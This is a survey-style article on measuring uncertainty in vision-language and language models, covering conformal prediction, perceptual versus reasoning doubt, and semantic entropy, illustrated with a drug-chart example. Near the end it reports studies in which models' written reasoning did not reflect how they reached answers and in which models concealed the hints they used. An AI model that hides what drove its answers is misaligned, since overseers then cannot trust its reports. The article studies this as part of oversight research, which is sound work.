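Both scores rely on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's confidence to produce a list of possible answers that includes the right one at a known minimum rate. Suppose the assistant has read nine drug charts for which the pharmacist knows the right dose. For each chart, engineers subtract the assistant's confidence in the right reading from 1. The nine results, from lowest to highest, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70.

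If a tenth chart is of the same kind, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so there is a 90% chance that it will not be the highest. Engineers therefore list every reading with a confidence of at least 0.30 (1 minus 0.70), and the right reading will be on the list at least 90% of the time. For a clear chart, with 93% confidence in 1.5, the list contains only 1.5. For a faint chart, with 55% confidence in 1.5 and 40% in 15, it contains both. A pharmacist could use the second list directly, because it names the two readings to tell apart.

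The method works even if the model's own confidence is badly calibrated. But the new charts must come from the same distribution as the nine old ones, and a ward with different handwriting could break the guarantee. The 90% is also an average over all charts, so the lists might succeed on every clear chart and fail on half of the faint ones.

### Separate scores for seeing and planning

Bhatt and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. A classifier attached to its vision encoder, the part that processes images, gives a confidence for each possible label of an object, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". They calibrated the classifier on 3,000 objects in 542 images from a driving simulator.

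For each new object, they run conformal prediction backwards and find the success rate at which only the top label stays on the list. On the faint drug chart, removing 15 from the list means requiring a confidence above 0.40. Eight of the nine calibration results are below the matching limit of 0.60, so the perception score is 8/9, or 89%. (They call this an "uncertainty score", although a higher score means less uncertainty.)

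The second score concerns the plan. The model writes instructions for a task, such as turning left at a traffic light. Software converts the instructions into a sequence of states, and a program called a model checker tests the sequence against ten driving rules expressed in logic. This can be slow, so the researchers do it in advance on 400 simulator images. On the road, the model only answers whether its plan obeys the rules, and the system uses the earlier results to convert its confidence in "yes" into a decision score.

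If the perception score is below 0.7, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits a moment, then takes a new image. It repeats this until the score is at least 0.7, and only then writes a plan. It carries out the plan if the decision score is also at least 0.7.

Despite the word "guarantee", these scores can rank images but don't give a minimum success rate for any one of them. The assistant was only 55% confident in its reading of the faint chart but gave it a score of 89%, because most of the calibration charts were easy. Conformal prediction requires engineers to fix the success rate before they see the new image, whereas Bhatt and colleagues find a different rate for each image after seeing it.

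The method also gives no score to objects that the robot fails to detect. The decision score's calibration uses only plans that passed the checker, so it measures how confident the model is in good plans rather than how often its confident plans are good. To justify using simulator data on real roads, the researchers showed that confidence was similar in both settings, but they compared only objects that the model had identified correctly, so they could have missed an increase in errors.

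They tested the system on 50 real driving scenes.

| Version of the system | Average perception score | Average decision score | Average probability that the plan obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first image only | 0.842 | 0.279 | not reported |
| Original model, new image when unsure | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Fine-tuned on plans that passed the checker | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
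| The same, leaving out uncertain images | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

New images improved perception but hardly helped planning, which was this model's main weakness. Averaging the perception score (0.842) and the planning score (0.279) would have hidden this difference. The average is 0.56, so a robot applying the same 0.7 threshold to it would have kept photographing scenes it could already see. Fine-tuning on checked plans produced most of the improvement, and using the perception score to leave out uncertain images added only 2.6 percentage points.

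The best version still broke a rule in four of the 50 scenes. All four plans had decision scores below 0.7, so blocking plans below that threshold would have prevented the violations. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how many good plans this would also have blocked. In the simulator, raising both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of objects identified correctly from 63% to 95%, but the average number of repeat looks rose from 0.3 to 3.6.

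This was an early demonstration with a weak model, and later systems use perceptual uncertainty in other ways. *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) extended uncertainty-guided planning to vehicles that communicate in ordinary language. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two driving systems that passed different amounts of uncertainty from perception to the planner, and the one that passed on more handled complex scenarios better.

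*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a household robot that treats the model's visual readings as uncertain evidence when planning, for example when it must fetch a bowl that is out of sight. *CPNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction to give a searching robot a calibrated list of possible next moves. In both systems a doubtful reading can affect the plan, whereas the 2024 robot either accepts an image or takes another.

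### Combining doubt about the input and the answer

*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) also measures two kinds of doubt, but combines them. The method starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that an encoder produces from images or questions so that related ones lie close together. An ordinary embedding is a single point, so it cannot represent doubt. The method trains a small add-on that replaces each point with a distribution, which has a centre and a spread. An ambiguous image or question should have a wide spread, and the two spreads together give a first estimate of uncertainty.

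For the second estimate, the model answers the question 50 times. The method converts each answer into an embedding and measures the volume that the embeddings fill, which is larger when the answers vary more. It gives more weight to answers that the model assigned a low probability.

Bayes' rule then combines the estimates into a weighted average:

combined estimate = (*w*₁ × input estimate + *w*₂ × answer estimate) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

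Each weight is 1 divided by the variance of that estimate, so the more precise estimate counts more. The final score adds a small allowance for the remaining uncertainty. The table shows each version's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5-13B on three sets of questions about images.

| Score | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input estimate only | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Answer estimate only | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
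| Combined | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The combined score beat all seven comparison methods, though the best of them was only 0.01 to 0.02 behind. The input estimate, the part closest to perceptual uncertainty, did much worse than chance on its own, so the model was right more often when its input looked more ambiguous. Reversing the ranking on OKVQA would give an AUROC of 0.77, so the estimate contains information but apparently doesn't measure the doubt it was meant to. The combination step fits a separate coefficient for the input estimate. That coefficient could be negative, which may be how the estimate still helps.

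A single score is enough for deciding whether to answer or abstain, which is how Zhang and Carlone intend to use it. But an overseer who wants to investigate can't tell from the score where the uncertainty came from, and the harmonic mean used by Xiao and colleagues has the same problem. Showing both estimates would not fully solve this, because an ambiguous question raises the input estimate even if the image is clear, and a blurred digit can raise the answer estimate by making the 50 answers vary.

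Zhang and Carlone also found that the score can miss numerical errors. Asked when an aircraft was made, the model confidently answered 1940 instead of 1930, and the uncertainty score was only 0.03.

### Confident answers about poor images

A model could at least warn its user when an image is too poor to read. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested whether models do this, using 200 each of brain scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation at two strengths, a weak one that left the image interpretable and a strong one meant to make a diagnosis impossible.

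Weak distortion reduced average accuracy by 3% on the brain scans, 9% on the retinal scans and 10% on the X-rays. With strong distortion, the models flagged poor quality in only 19.4%, 12.8% and 11.5% of cases, respectively. These are averages, and individual rates varied widely. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of brain scans with strong noise but none with strong rotation. As Cheng and colleagues note, rotation changes only an image's orientation, so the lack of a warning there is less worrying.

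The instructions mattered too. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of noisy brain scans under an ordinary prompt but only 5.1% when it had to answer in a fixed format. A hospital that wants warnings should therefore include a place for them in the required format.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but a larger study that included some newer ones found a related problem. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 24,894 questions about medical images. Three radiologists set the degree of distortion and removed images that had lost the details needed for an answer. The researchers measured confidence by how consistent ten repeated answers were. As image quality fell, the models became less accurate but stayed inappropriately confident. One model found a liver lesion in a clean scan, then missed it with similar confidence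 in a distorted scan where it was still visible.

Accuracy fell by an average of only three to four percentage points over both levels of distortion, although Liu and colleagues describe a severe collapse. Their measure of overconfidence subtracts accuracy from a consistency score on a different scale, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. For example, if ten answers to a four-option question split seven to three, the consistency score is 0.56, which doesn't mean a 56% chance of being right. But the gap grows as images get worse, which shows that consistency fails to track the loss of accuracy.

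### When the image contradicts expectation

A model may also get an image wrong because it expects something else. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) paired strange pictures with sentences that invite an ordinary ending. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence begins "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the two models tested gave "moon" probabilities of 78% and 100%. With it, these fell to 17% and 0.02%, and "sun" became more likely than "moon". Across more than 400 such conflicts, the models kept to the ordinary answer in only 27% and 24% of cases.

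*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used the same pictures to study when models follow their expectation instead of the image. Eleven open models followed a clear image in 64% to 82% of conflicts and their expectation in the rest. They were less likely to follow the image when its quality was poor or when their expectation was strong, which the researchers measured by asking the question without the image. In models for which the researchers could control the blur precisely, the strongest blur reduced the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 points, whether the expectation was weak or strong. Image clarity also mattered for three current commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

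The models were less inclined to follow the image when the object that contradicted their expectation was turned grey, but turning an equal area elsewhere grey had almost no effect. A smudge over the decimal point on a drug chart could therefore make the assistant report the usual dose, even if the rest of the page is sharp.

Such an error is hard to classify as perceptual. Earlier studies that Vankadaru and DuTell cite found that researchers can often recover the correct visual evidence from a model's internal states even when its answer follows expectation. In Vankadaru and DuTell's own experiments, this evidence reached the place where the model forms its answer 53% to 74% of the way through the network, well after the encoder had finished. The perception score of Bhatt and colleagues and the input estimate in FUSE both come from the encoder, so they might show little doubt about an object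 that the model encodes correctly but omits from its answer.

Following the image is not always right, either. If a prescriber clearly writes 15 by mistake, the assistant should read 15 but should not recommend that dose. The pharmacist needs the reading and the judgement separately to tell the prescriber's mistake from a misreading by the assistant.

### Checks without access to the model's internals

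A practitioner can test for perceptual problems by changing the image or the instructions. The simplest test is to ask the same question with the image removed or replaced by a plain grey one. If the assistant still recommends a dose based on 1.5 milligrams per kilogram, its expectation alone was enough to produce that answer. When Vankadaru and DuTell substituted a grey image on three LLaVA models, nearly all the answers that had followed the image in a conflict disappeared. But if 1.5 is the usual dose, the assistant may have read it correctly even though it would have guessed the same number without the image. And a changed answer shows only that the image had an influence, since misreading the dose as 15 would also produce an answer that differs from the guess.

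Blurring the image in steps shows how much the answer depends on clarity, but some models first shrink every picture to a few hundred pixels across, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. For three such models, Vankadaru and DuTell found almost no effect of clarity when they blurred the full-size image, and a clear effect when they blurred it after resizing. Blurring before resizing can therefore make a reading seem robust when it isn't. Even a well-designed blur test can't distinguish a robust reading from an answer that ignores the image. Some distortions also improve answers. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, light cropping raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on brain scans by 13%.

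Asking the assistant to transcribe what it sees before it answers lets a person check the transcription against the page. If the assistant first writes "15 mg per kg", the pharmacist can look for a decimal point. However, the same expectation can shape both the transcription and the answer, and the transcription won't include a mark that the model overlooked. The answer also may not follow from the transcription. When Cheng and colleagues asked MedGemma, a medical model, to reason step by step about chest X-rays, its conclusion contradicted its own description in 20% of cases, and in 43% after they added slight motion blur.

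The third check is to repeat the reading on copies of the image with small changes in brightness, cropping or angle. If some copies give 1.5 and others 15, the decimal point is in doubt. The check can raise false alarms, because rotation reduced accuracy on every type of scan Cheng and colleagues tested, even though it removes little information. It also misses any error the model makes on every copy, and the consistent answers to poor images in MedQ-Deg suggest that such errors are common.

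Altered copies also cannot supply a detail that the camera failed to capture. Vankadaru and DuTell found that sharpening an already clear object did not make models more likely to follow the image. Restoring the object in heavily blurred images made models 10 to 35 percentage points more likely to do so, but the restoration used the original picture.

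## Measuring doubt about how the model reasoned

Engineers can also use a written transcription to separate doubt about reasoning from doubt about perception. They have the model write down what it read, hold that text fixed, and sample the reasoning many times. Every run starts from the same reading, so variation in the answers comes from later steps. They then repeat the test with a fresh transcription for each run. If the answers vary more, the extra variation comes from perception.

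### Holding the transcription fixed

The comparison rests on an identity:

H(Y) = I(Y, T) + H(Y | T)

Y is the answer and T is the transcription. The formula is the entropy formula for ensembles, with the transcription in place of the model's parameters. Hou and colleagues similarly put clarifications in place of the parameters. The mutual information I(Y, T) serves as the perceptual part, and H(Y | T), the average entropy that remains once the transcription is fixed, serves as the inferential part.

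The table applies the identity to four invented versions of the drug chart example, with entropy in bits.

| Dose per kilogram the assistant reads | Dose it recommends | Total | Perceptual | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or 15, equally often | Always 105 mg after 1.5, always 1,050 mg after 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 or 15, equally often | 105 mg or 231 mg, equally often, after either reading | 1 | 0 | 1 |
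| 1.5 or 15, equally often | 105 mg or 231 mg after 1.5, 1,050 mg or 2,310 mg after 15, all equally often | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 every time | Always 1,050 mg | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the assistant treats 15 as an obvious slip for 1.5 but converts pounds to kilograms only half the time. Its readings vary, but the dose doesn't depend on them, so the perceptual part is zero. The method therefore counts perceptual doubt only when it affects the answer, which is when a pharmacist needs to know about it.

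The last row shows the method's main weakness, which it shares with other measures based on variation: a consistent misreading produces no measured doubt.

The inferential part also includes uncertainty from missing or unreliable knowledge. If the assistant recalls the drug interaction in only half its runs, for example, the dose varies even when the transcription is fixed. Engineers also need several answers for each transcription. With only one, the remaining entropy always comes out as zero, so all the variation looks perceptual.

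### Testing against a known reading

Engineers can catch a consistent misreading if they already know what the image contains. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew pictures of text puzzles, so the original text served as the correct transcription. The puzzles were Sudoku and graph colouring, in which the model must colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points match.

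A model's perception counted as right only if its transcription matched the original exactly. The model then reasoned again from the correct transcription, and this second attempt determined its reasoning score. Judging the reasoning against the model's own transcription would have been simpler, but a model could then have scored well by misreading a puzzle as an easier one.

The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, before and after post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns from worked examples or rewards. Both models started near zero on reasoning and perception accuracy. On Sudoku, training on worked examples raised reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points for Qwen and 44.8 for InternVL, but raised perception accuracy by only 9.8 and 0.2 points. After this training, InternVL could solve about 45% of the puzzles when given the correct grid,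 but only 0.8% when it had to read the grid from a picture.

This happened because transcriptions made up only about 2% of the text in the worked examples, so they had little influence on training. Giving them more weight raised accuracy on the whole task by 10 to 18 points. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, had a similar bias for a different reason. The reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception, because an accurate transcription gets no reward if the reasoning then fails. An extra reward for accurate transcription raised overall accuracy by 2 to 6 points in three of four settings and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth.

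An overseer should therefore be wary of assuming that a post-trained model that reasons well has also read its input correctly. The size of the gap may differ on other tasks, though, because requiring an exact match is a severe test. A model that read each of the 81 Sudoku cells correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole grid right in about 8% of puzzles.

The results also show why an overseer can't multiply a perception score by a reasoning score. After reinforcement learning, Qwen read 22.6% of the graphs correctly and reasoned correctly on 31.0%. If the two were independent, it would get both right 7% of the time, but it solved 18.8% of the graphs. Graphs that are easy to read are probably also easy to colour, and a colouring can be valid despite a small misreading.

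Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, ran a similar test on existing physics and geometry problems, replacing each diagram with a description written by a person. This raised average accuracy across five models from 46.9% to 73.2% on Geometry3K, a set of school problems, but only from 32.1% to 32.4% on geometry problems from mathematical olympiads. Perception was evidently a major obstacle in the school problems and a minor one in the olympiad problems.

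With the description, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the diagram, but Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7% of those it had failed. Some of those successes may be luck, since a model that fails once can succeed on a second try with the same diagram. Jaiswal and colleagues also count recognising the physical principle in a diagram as perception, so a good description may supply knowledge as well as a correct reading.

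### How written reasoning distorts confidence scores

These methods require the model to reason in writing, which can make other measures of its doubt less reliable. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared vision-language models that answered directly with the same models prompted to reason step by step. They measured confidence in several ways, including the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, the model's own report of whether it was confident, and the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common answer.

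The paper measures ranking mainly by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the score gives every wrong answer lower confidence than every right one, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, first without written reasoning and then with it.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by self-report | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
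| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision, the two datasets that demand the most reasoning, and lowered it on the other two. It made answer probability a worse guide to errors on all four datasets, both for this model and for three others. On MathVista, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason got 80.3% of the questions right, but its answer probability was an even worse guide, ranking its answers no better than chance (0.01).

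Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model gives its final one. If the drug assistant has just written "so the dose is 1,050 milligrams", it will almost certainly repeat that figure as its answer. The answer gets a high probability because it matches the preceding text, whether or not that text is right.

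To test this explanation, they took 3,900 OK-VQA responses in which the answer appeared in the reasoning, covered each mention of it, and recomputed the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Covering the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the effect. The test is less clear on MathVista, where covering random words made the ranking much worse, possibly because it removed steps needed for the calculation.

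### Agreement across samples

Agreement avoids this problem because the model reasons from scratch in each sample. Suppose it concludes that the dose is 105 milligrams in six of ten runs and 231 milligrams in the other four. In each run it may give its answer a probability near 100%, but only 60% of the runs agree on 105. Welch and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved the ranking by agreement for all four on every dataset except Oxford Pets.

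On Oxford Pets, it made the ranking worse for all four. Identifying a breed depends mostly on perception, and Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probability without reasoning (0.71) was a much better guide than any score with reasoning. An engineer who wants a confidence score for a reading should therefore probably take it before the model reasons.

Agreement also became better calibrated with reasoning in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, though it was still far from accurate on hard questions. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the calibration error for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.53 to 0.34. Measuring agreement can also take a lot of computation. The version of Qwen trained to reason wrote about 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per MathVista question, so ten samples would take about 14,000.

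A more serious limitation is that reasoning can make a model's mistakes more consistent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two text-only Qwen3 models on and off without changing their parameters, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the figure for the larger model rose from 0.30 to 0.49 with reasoning on. It rose in all ten comparisons across five datasets, nine of which had enough problems on which both modes made errors.

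This is compatible with the improvement that Welch and colleagues found. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement among samples can therefore become a better guide overall while the remaining errors become harder to notice. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that tested a related score, based on how much the answers varied in meaning. Its AUROC was only 0.46 on errors that the model repeated in every sample, compared with 0.88 on other errors.

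One way to reduce the risk of repeated errors is to ask different models. In *CUSP*, Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) pooled the answers of three vision-language models at a time and measured how much the models disagreed. For commercial models, disagreement detected wrong pooled answers with an AUROC of 0.82. But they warn that different models can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Following doubt through the reasoning

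Engineers can also look for doubt within a single piece of reasoning, which costs less than repeated sampling. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, did this with five text-only models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded three quantities at each token:

- the entropy over all possible next tokens
- *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token that the model chose
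- the squared length of the gradient, the epistemic score from the earlier work on gradients

They also computed each quantity for the model's final answer, to see how doubt about it changed as the reasoning progressed. This gave six series of numbers for each response. They reduced each series to five features: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the text, its overall slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier then used these 30 features to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

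On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 for the five models. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, so the method was barely better than chance for some models. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset, which requires answers already marked right or wrong.

Most of the information came from doubt about the next token, and a single feature was often nearly as good as all 30. For Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, next-token entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.81 for the full set. The first 300 tokens were enough to reach up to 0.80, which suggests that a system could stop some bad attempts early. But solutions to school problems can be short, so 300 tokens may cover much of the text.

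Uncertainty was generally higher throughout wrong solutions, and fell less as the reasoning went on. The shape of the decline is a less reliable sign of error. The paper's abstract describes the decline as steeper and less linear in correct solutions, while its discussion associates a steeper and more linear decline with errors. In the detailed results, the decline was more linear in correct solutions for Llama 3.1, but in incorrect solutions for the models trained to reason.

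A rise in uncertainty can sometimes point to the step that went wrong. In one example, Qwen 3 had to calculate how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. It correctly calculated 50% and 25%, then answered with the ratio, 200%, when the answer key gave the difference, 25 percentage points. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding average where the model chose the ratio. But there were many earlier peaks, and the largest came at formatting boundaries such as the heading for the final answer. The question's wording also allows either interpretation, so the mismatch arguably reflects ambiguous input rather than faulty reasoning.

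Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) found in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* that such false peaks are common. In some models, formatting and connecting words such as "wait" and "thus" accounted for up to 41% of the highest-entropy positions. An overseer who checked every peak would spend much of the time on places where the model was only choosing how to phrase or lay out the next step.

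Doubt may also be most informative early in the reasoning. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict failure from opening portions of reasoning texts and from the full texts. For some combinations of model and dataset, an opening portion predicted failure better, which they interpret as the model settling early on a wrong approach. For others, the full text was best, which suggests that the model stayed unsure throughout. The predictions of this two-part account held in 20 of 23 combinations.

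Agreement between samples should work well when a model stays unsure, but it may miss errors when the model settles early on the same wrong approach in every sample. Signals from a single text could help in those cases. However, Thoria and colleagues classify combinations of model and dataset, so an overseer can't use their labels to identify which kind of failure a particular answer might be.

In vision-language models, the tokens that signal trouble may reflect errors in reading the image more often than errors in logic. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) examined tokens in failed reasoning where uncertainty didn't match dependence on the image. It classifies 68.5% of them as perception errors and 18.8% as reasoning errors. A peak in uncertainty therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has reasoned badly.

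### When the text did not produce the answer

A common objection to all these methods is that a model's written reasoning may not be the process that produced its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in the large models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, detectors trained to predict the final answer from the models' internal states could identify it long before the text revealed it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step and then write further steps that leave its probability unchanged.

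Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it in only 1% to 20% of cases.

But on difficult science questions, Boppana and colleagues found signs of genuine reasoning in the text. Passages where a model changed course appeared almost only in responses where the detectors also registered a large shift. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. The objection is therefore strongest for easy questions, which the model could have answered without reasoning.

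When the text doesn't describe the real process, some methods are also affected more than others. Agreement depends only on the final answers, and the classifiers trained on uncertainty need only predict errors. The method that separates perceptual from inferential doubt by fixing the transcription is more vulnerable. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between cases where information passes from the prompt through the reasoning text to the answer and cases where it bypasses the text. On the drug chart, bypassing the text would mean getting the dose directly from the photograph. If the transcription is fixed at 1.5 but the assistant still consults the photograph and uses 15 in half its runs, the method counts perceptual doubt as inferential.

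Engineers can test for the shortcut by changing the transcription, an approach that *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes for reasoning in general. If they change 1.5 to 2 and the recommended dose rises from 105 to 140 milligrams, the assistant is using the text. If the dose stays at 105, the split is unreliable for that chart. An assistant can pass this test and still reason incorrectly, since it can faithfully follow a calculation that contains an error.

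Removing the image blocks the shortcut altogether. Jaiswal and colleagues did this by replacing diagrams with descriptions, whereas Wu and colleagues kept the image. Without the image, the model loses any detail that the transcription omitted and may guess at it. A 2025 paper, *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, goes further by passing image descriptions to a separate text-only model, which answered over 75% of the questions correctly when the descriptions came from the stronger vision-language models. The text-only model can't misread the image, but sampling it repeatedly measures its own doubt rather than that of the assistant the pharmacist uses.

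## Measuring doubt about what the model knows

Fixing the transcription can't separate faulty reasoning from missing knowledge. Researchers have therefore developed separate tests of knowledge, mostly using short factual questions that need little reasoning.

An overseer may find it hard to tell four situations apart:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | The drug interaction was not in the training data |
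| The model learned the fact but doesn't recall it here | The assistant mentions the interaction when asked about the second drug, but not when asked about the first |
| The fact has gone out of date | The assistant learned to reduce the dose by a quarter, but the guideline now recommends half |
| The question has several right answers | Two other drugs would avoid the interaction, and the assistant names one or the other |

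In each case, the assistant's answer may differ from the pharmacist's reference book. Outdated facts are especially hard to detect from the model's own doubt, because a model may state them consistently and confidently. Comparing the date of the training data with the date of the guideline may be more useful. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) mention EverGreenQA, a 2025 dataset of questions with time-sensitive answers, but they class this problem as ambiguity in the question.

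### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts, leaving out facts that change over time. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To check recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at that club. The model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

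The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Rare facts were harder to recall, even when stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones.

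The definitions make recall failures look more common. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions, so a model that passes three is counted as failing to recall the fact. Models may also store specialist facts, such as drug interactions, less well than facts from Wikipedia.

Letting a model reason before it answers gives a rough indication of whether it has stored a fact. With reasoning, models built for it correctly gave 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not directly recalled, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored.

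### Estimating the chance that the model knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues developed two early tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). One of them, P(True), is the probability that a model gives to "true" when it judges its own answer. This judgement often improved when the model first saw several of its other answers.

P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", is a score given to a question before the model answers it. The researchers had a model with 52 billion parameters answer each training question 30 times and used the share of right answers as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of 67%. They then trained the model, with a small extra output, to predict this target from its internal state at the end of the question.

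P(IK) distinguished new trivia questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. The version trained only on trivia reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on story completion and 0.62 on school mathematics problems. Training on more kinds of task raised the school mathematics figure to 0.75, although the training still included no problems from that set.

P(IK) predicts whether the model will answer correctly, so a low score on a mathematics problem may reflect doubt about the reasoning rather than a missing fact. It may also reflect how hard the question is for any model. To test the second possibility, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data. Each model's average P(IK) was only about six percentage points higher on questions that it alone answered correctly than on questions that only the other model answered correctly.

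Questions with many right answers can make P(IK) misleadingly high. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be correct about three-quarters of the time, so it would seem to have a 75% chance of knowing the answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to a question. Another language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy over the groups.

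Suppose the pharmacist asks how the second drug affects the dose, and the model's five sampled answers are "halve it", "give 50%", "reduce it by half", "no change" and "the usual dose". All five are worded differently, so the entropy over wordings is 2.32 bits. Three of them mean that the dose should be halved and two mean that it should stay the same, so the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If all five had meant "halve it", the semantic entropy would be zero.

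Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the correct mutation in some runs and a different one in others. In tests on older models, such as Llama 2, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning.

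The software can group answers wrongly. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. The sampling settings also affect the result. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that chose option D with almost complete certainty. Its five sampled answers, however, were D, A, B, D and C, which gave a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. A model that certain would almost never give four different answers in five samples, so these presumably came from more random settings.

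Semantic entropy is low when a model confidently repeats a falsehood, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model is wrong in nearly half of the cases where all its samples agree. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

The score can also be high when nothing is wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking how many levels the video game Pac-Man has. Valid answers include 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). A predictor based only on semantic entropy put the chance of error at 74%, but adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity reduced this to almost zero.

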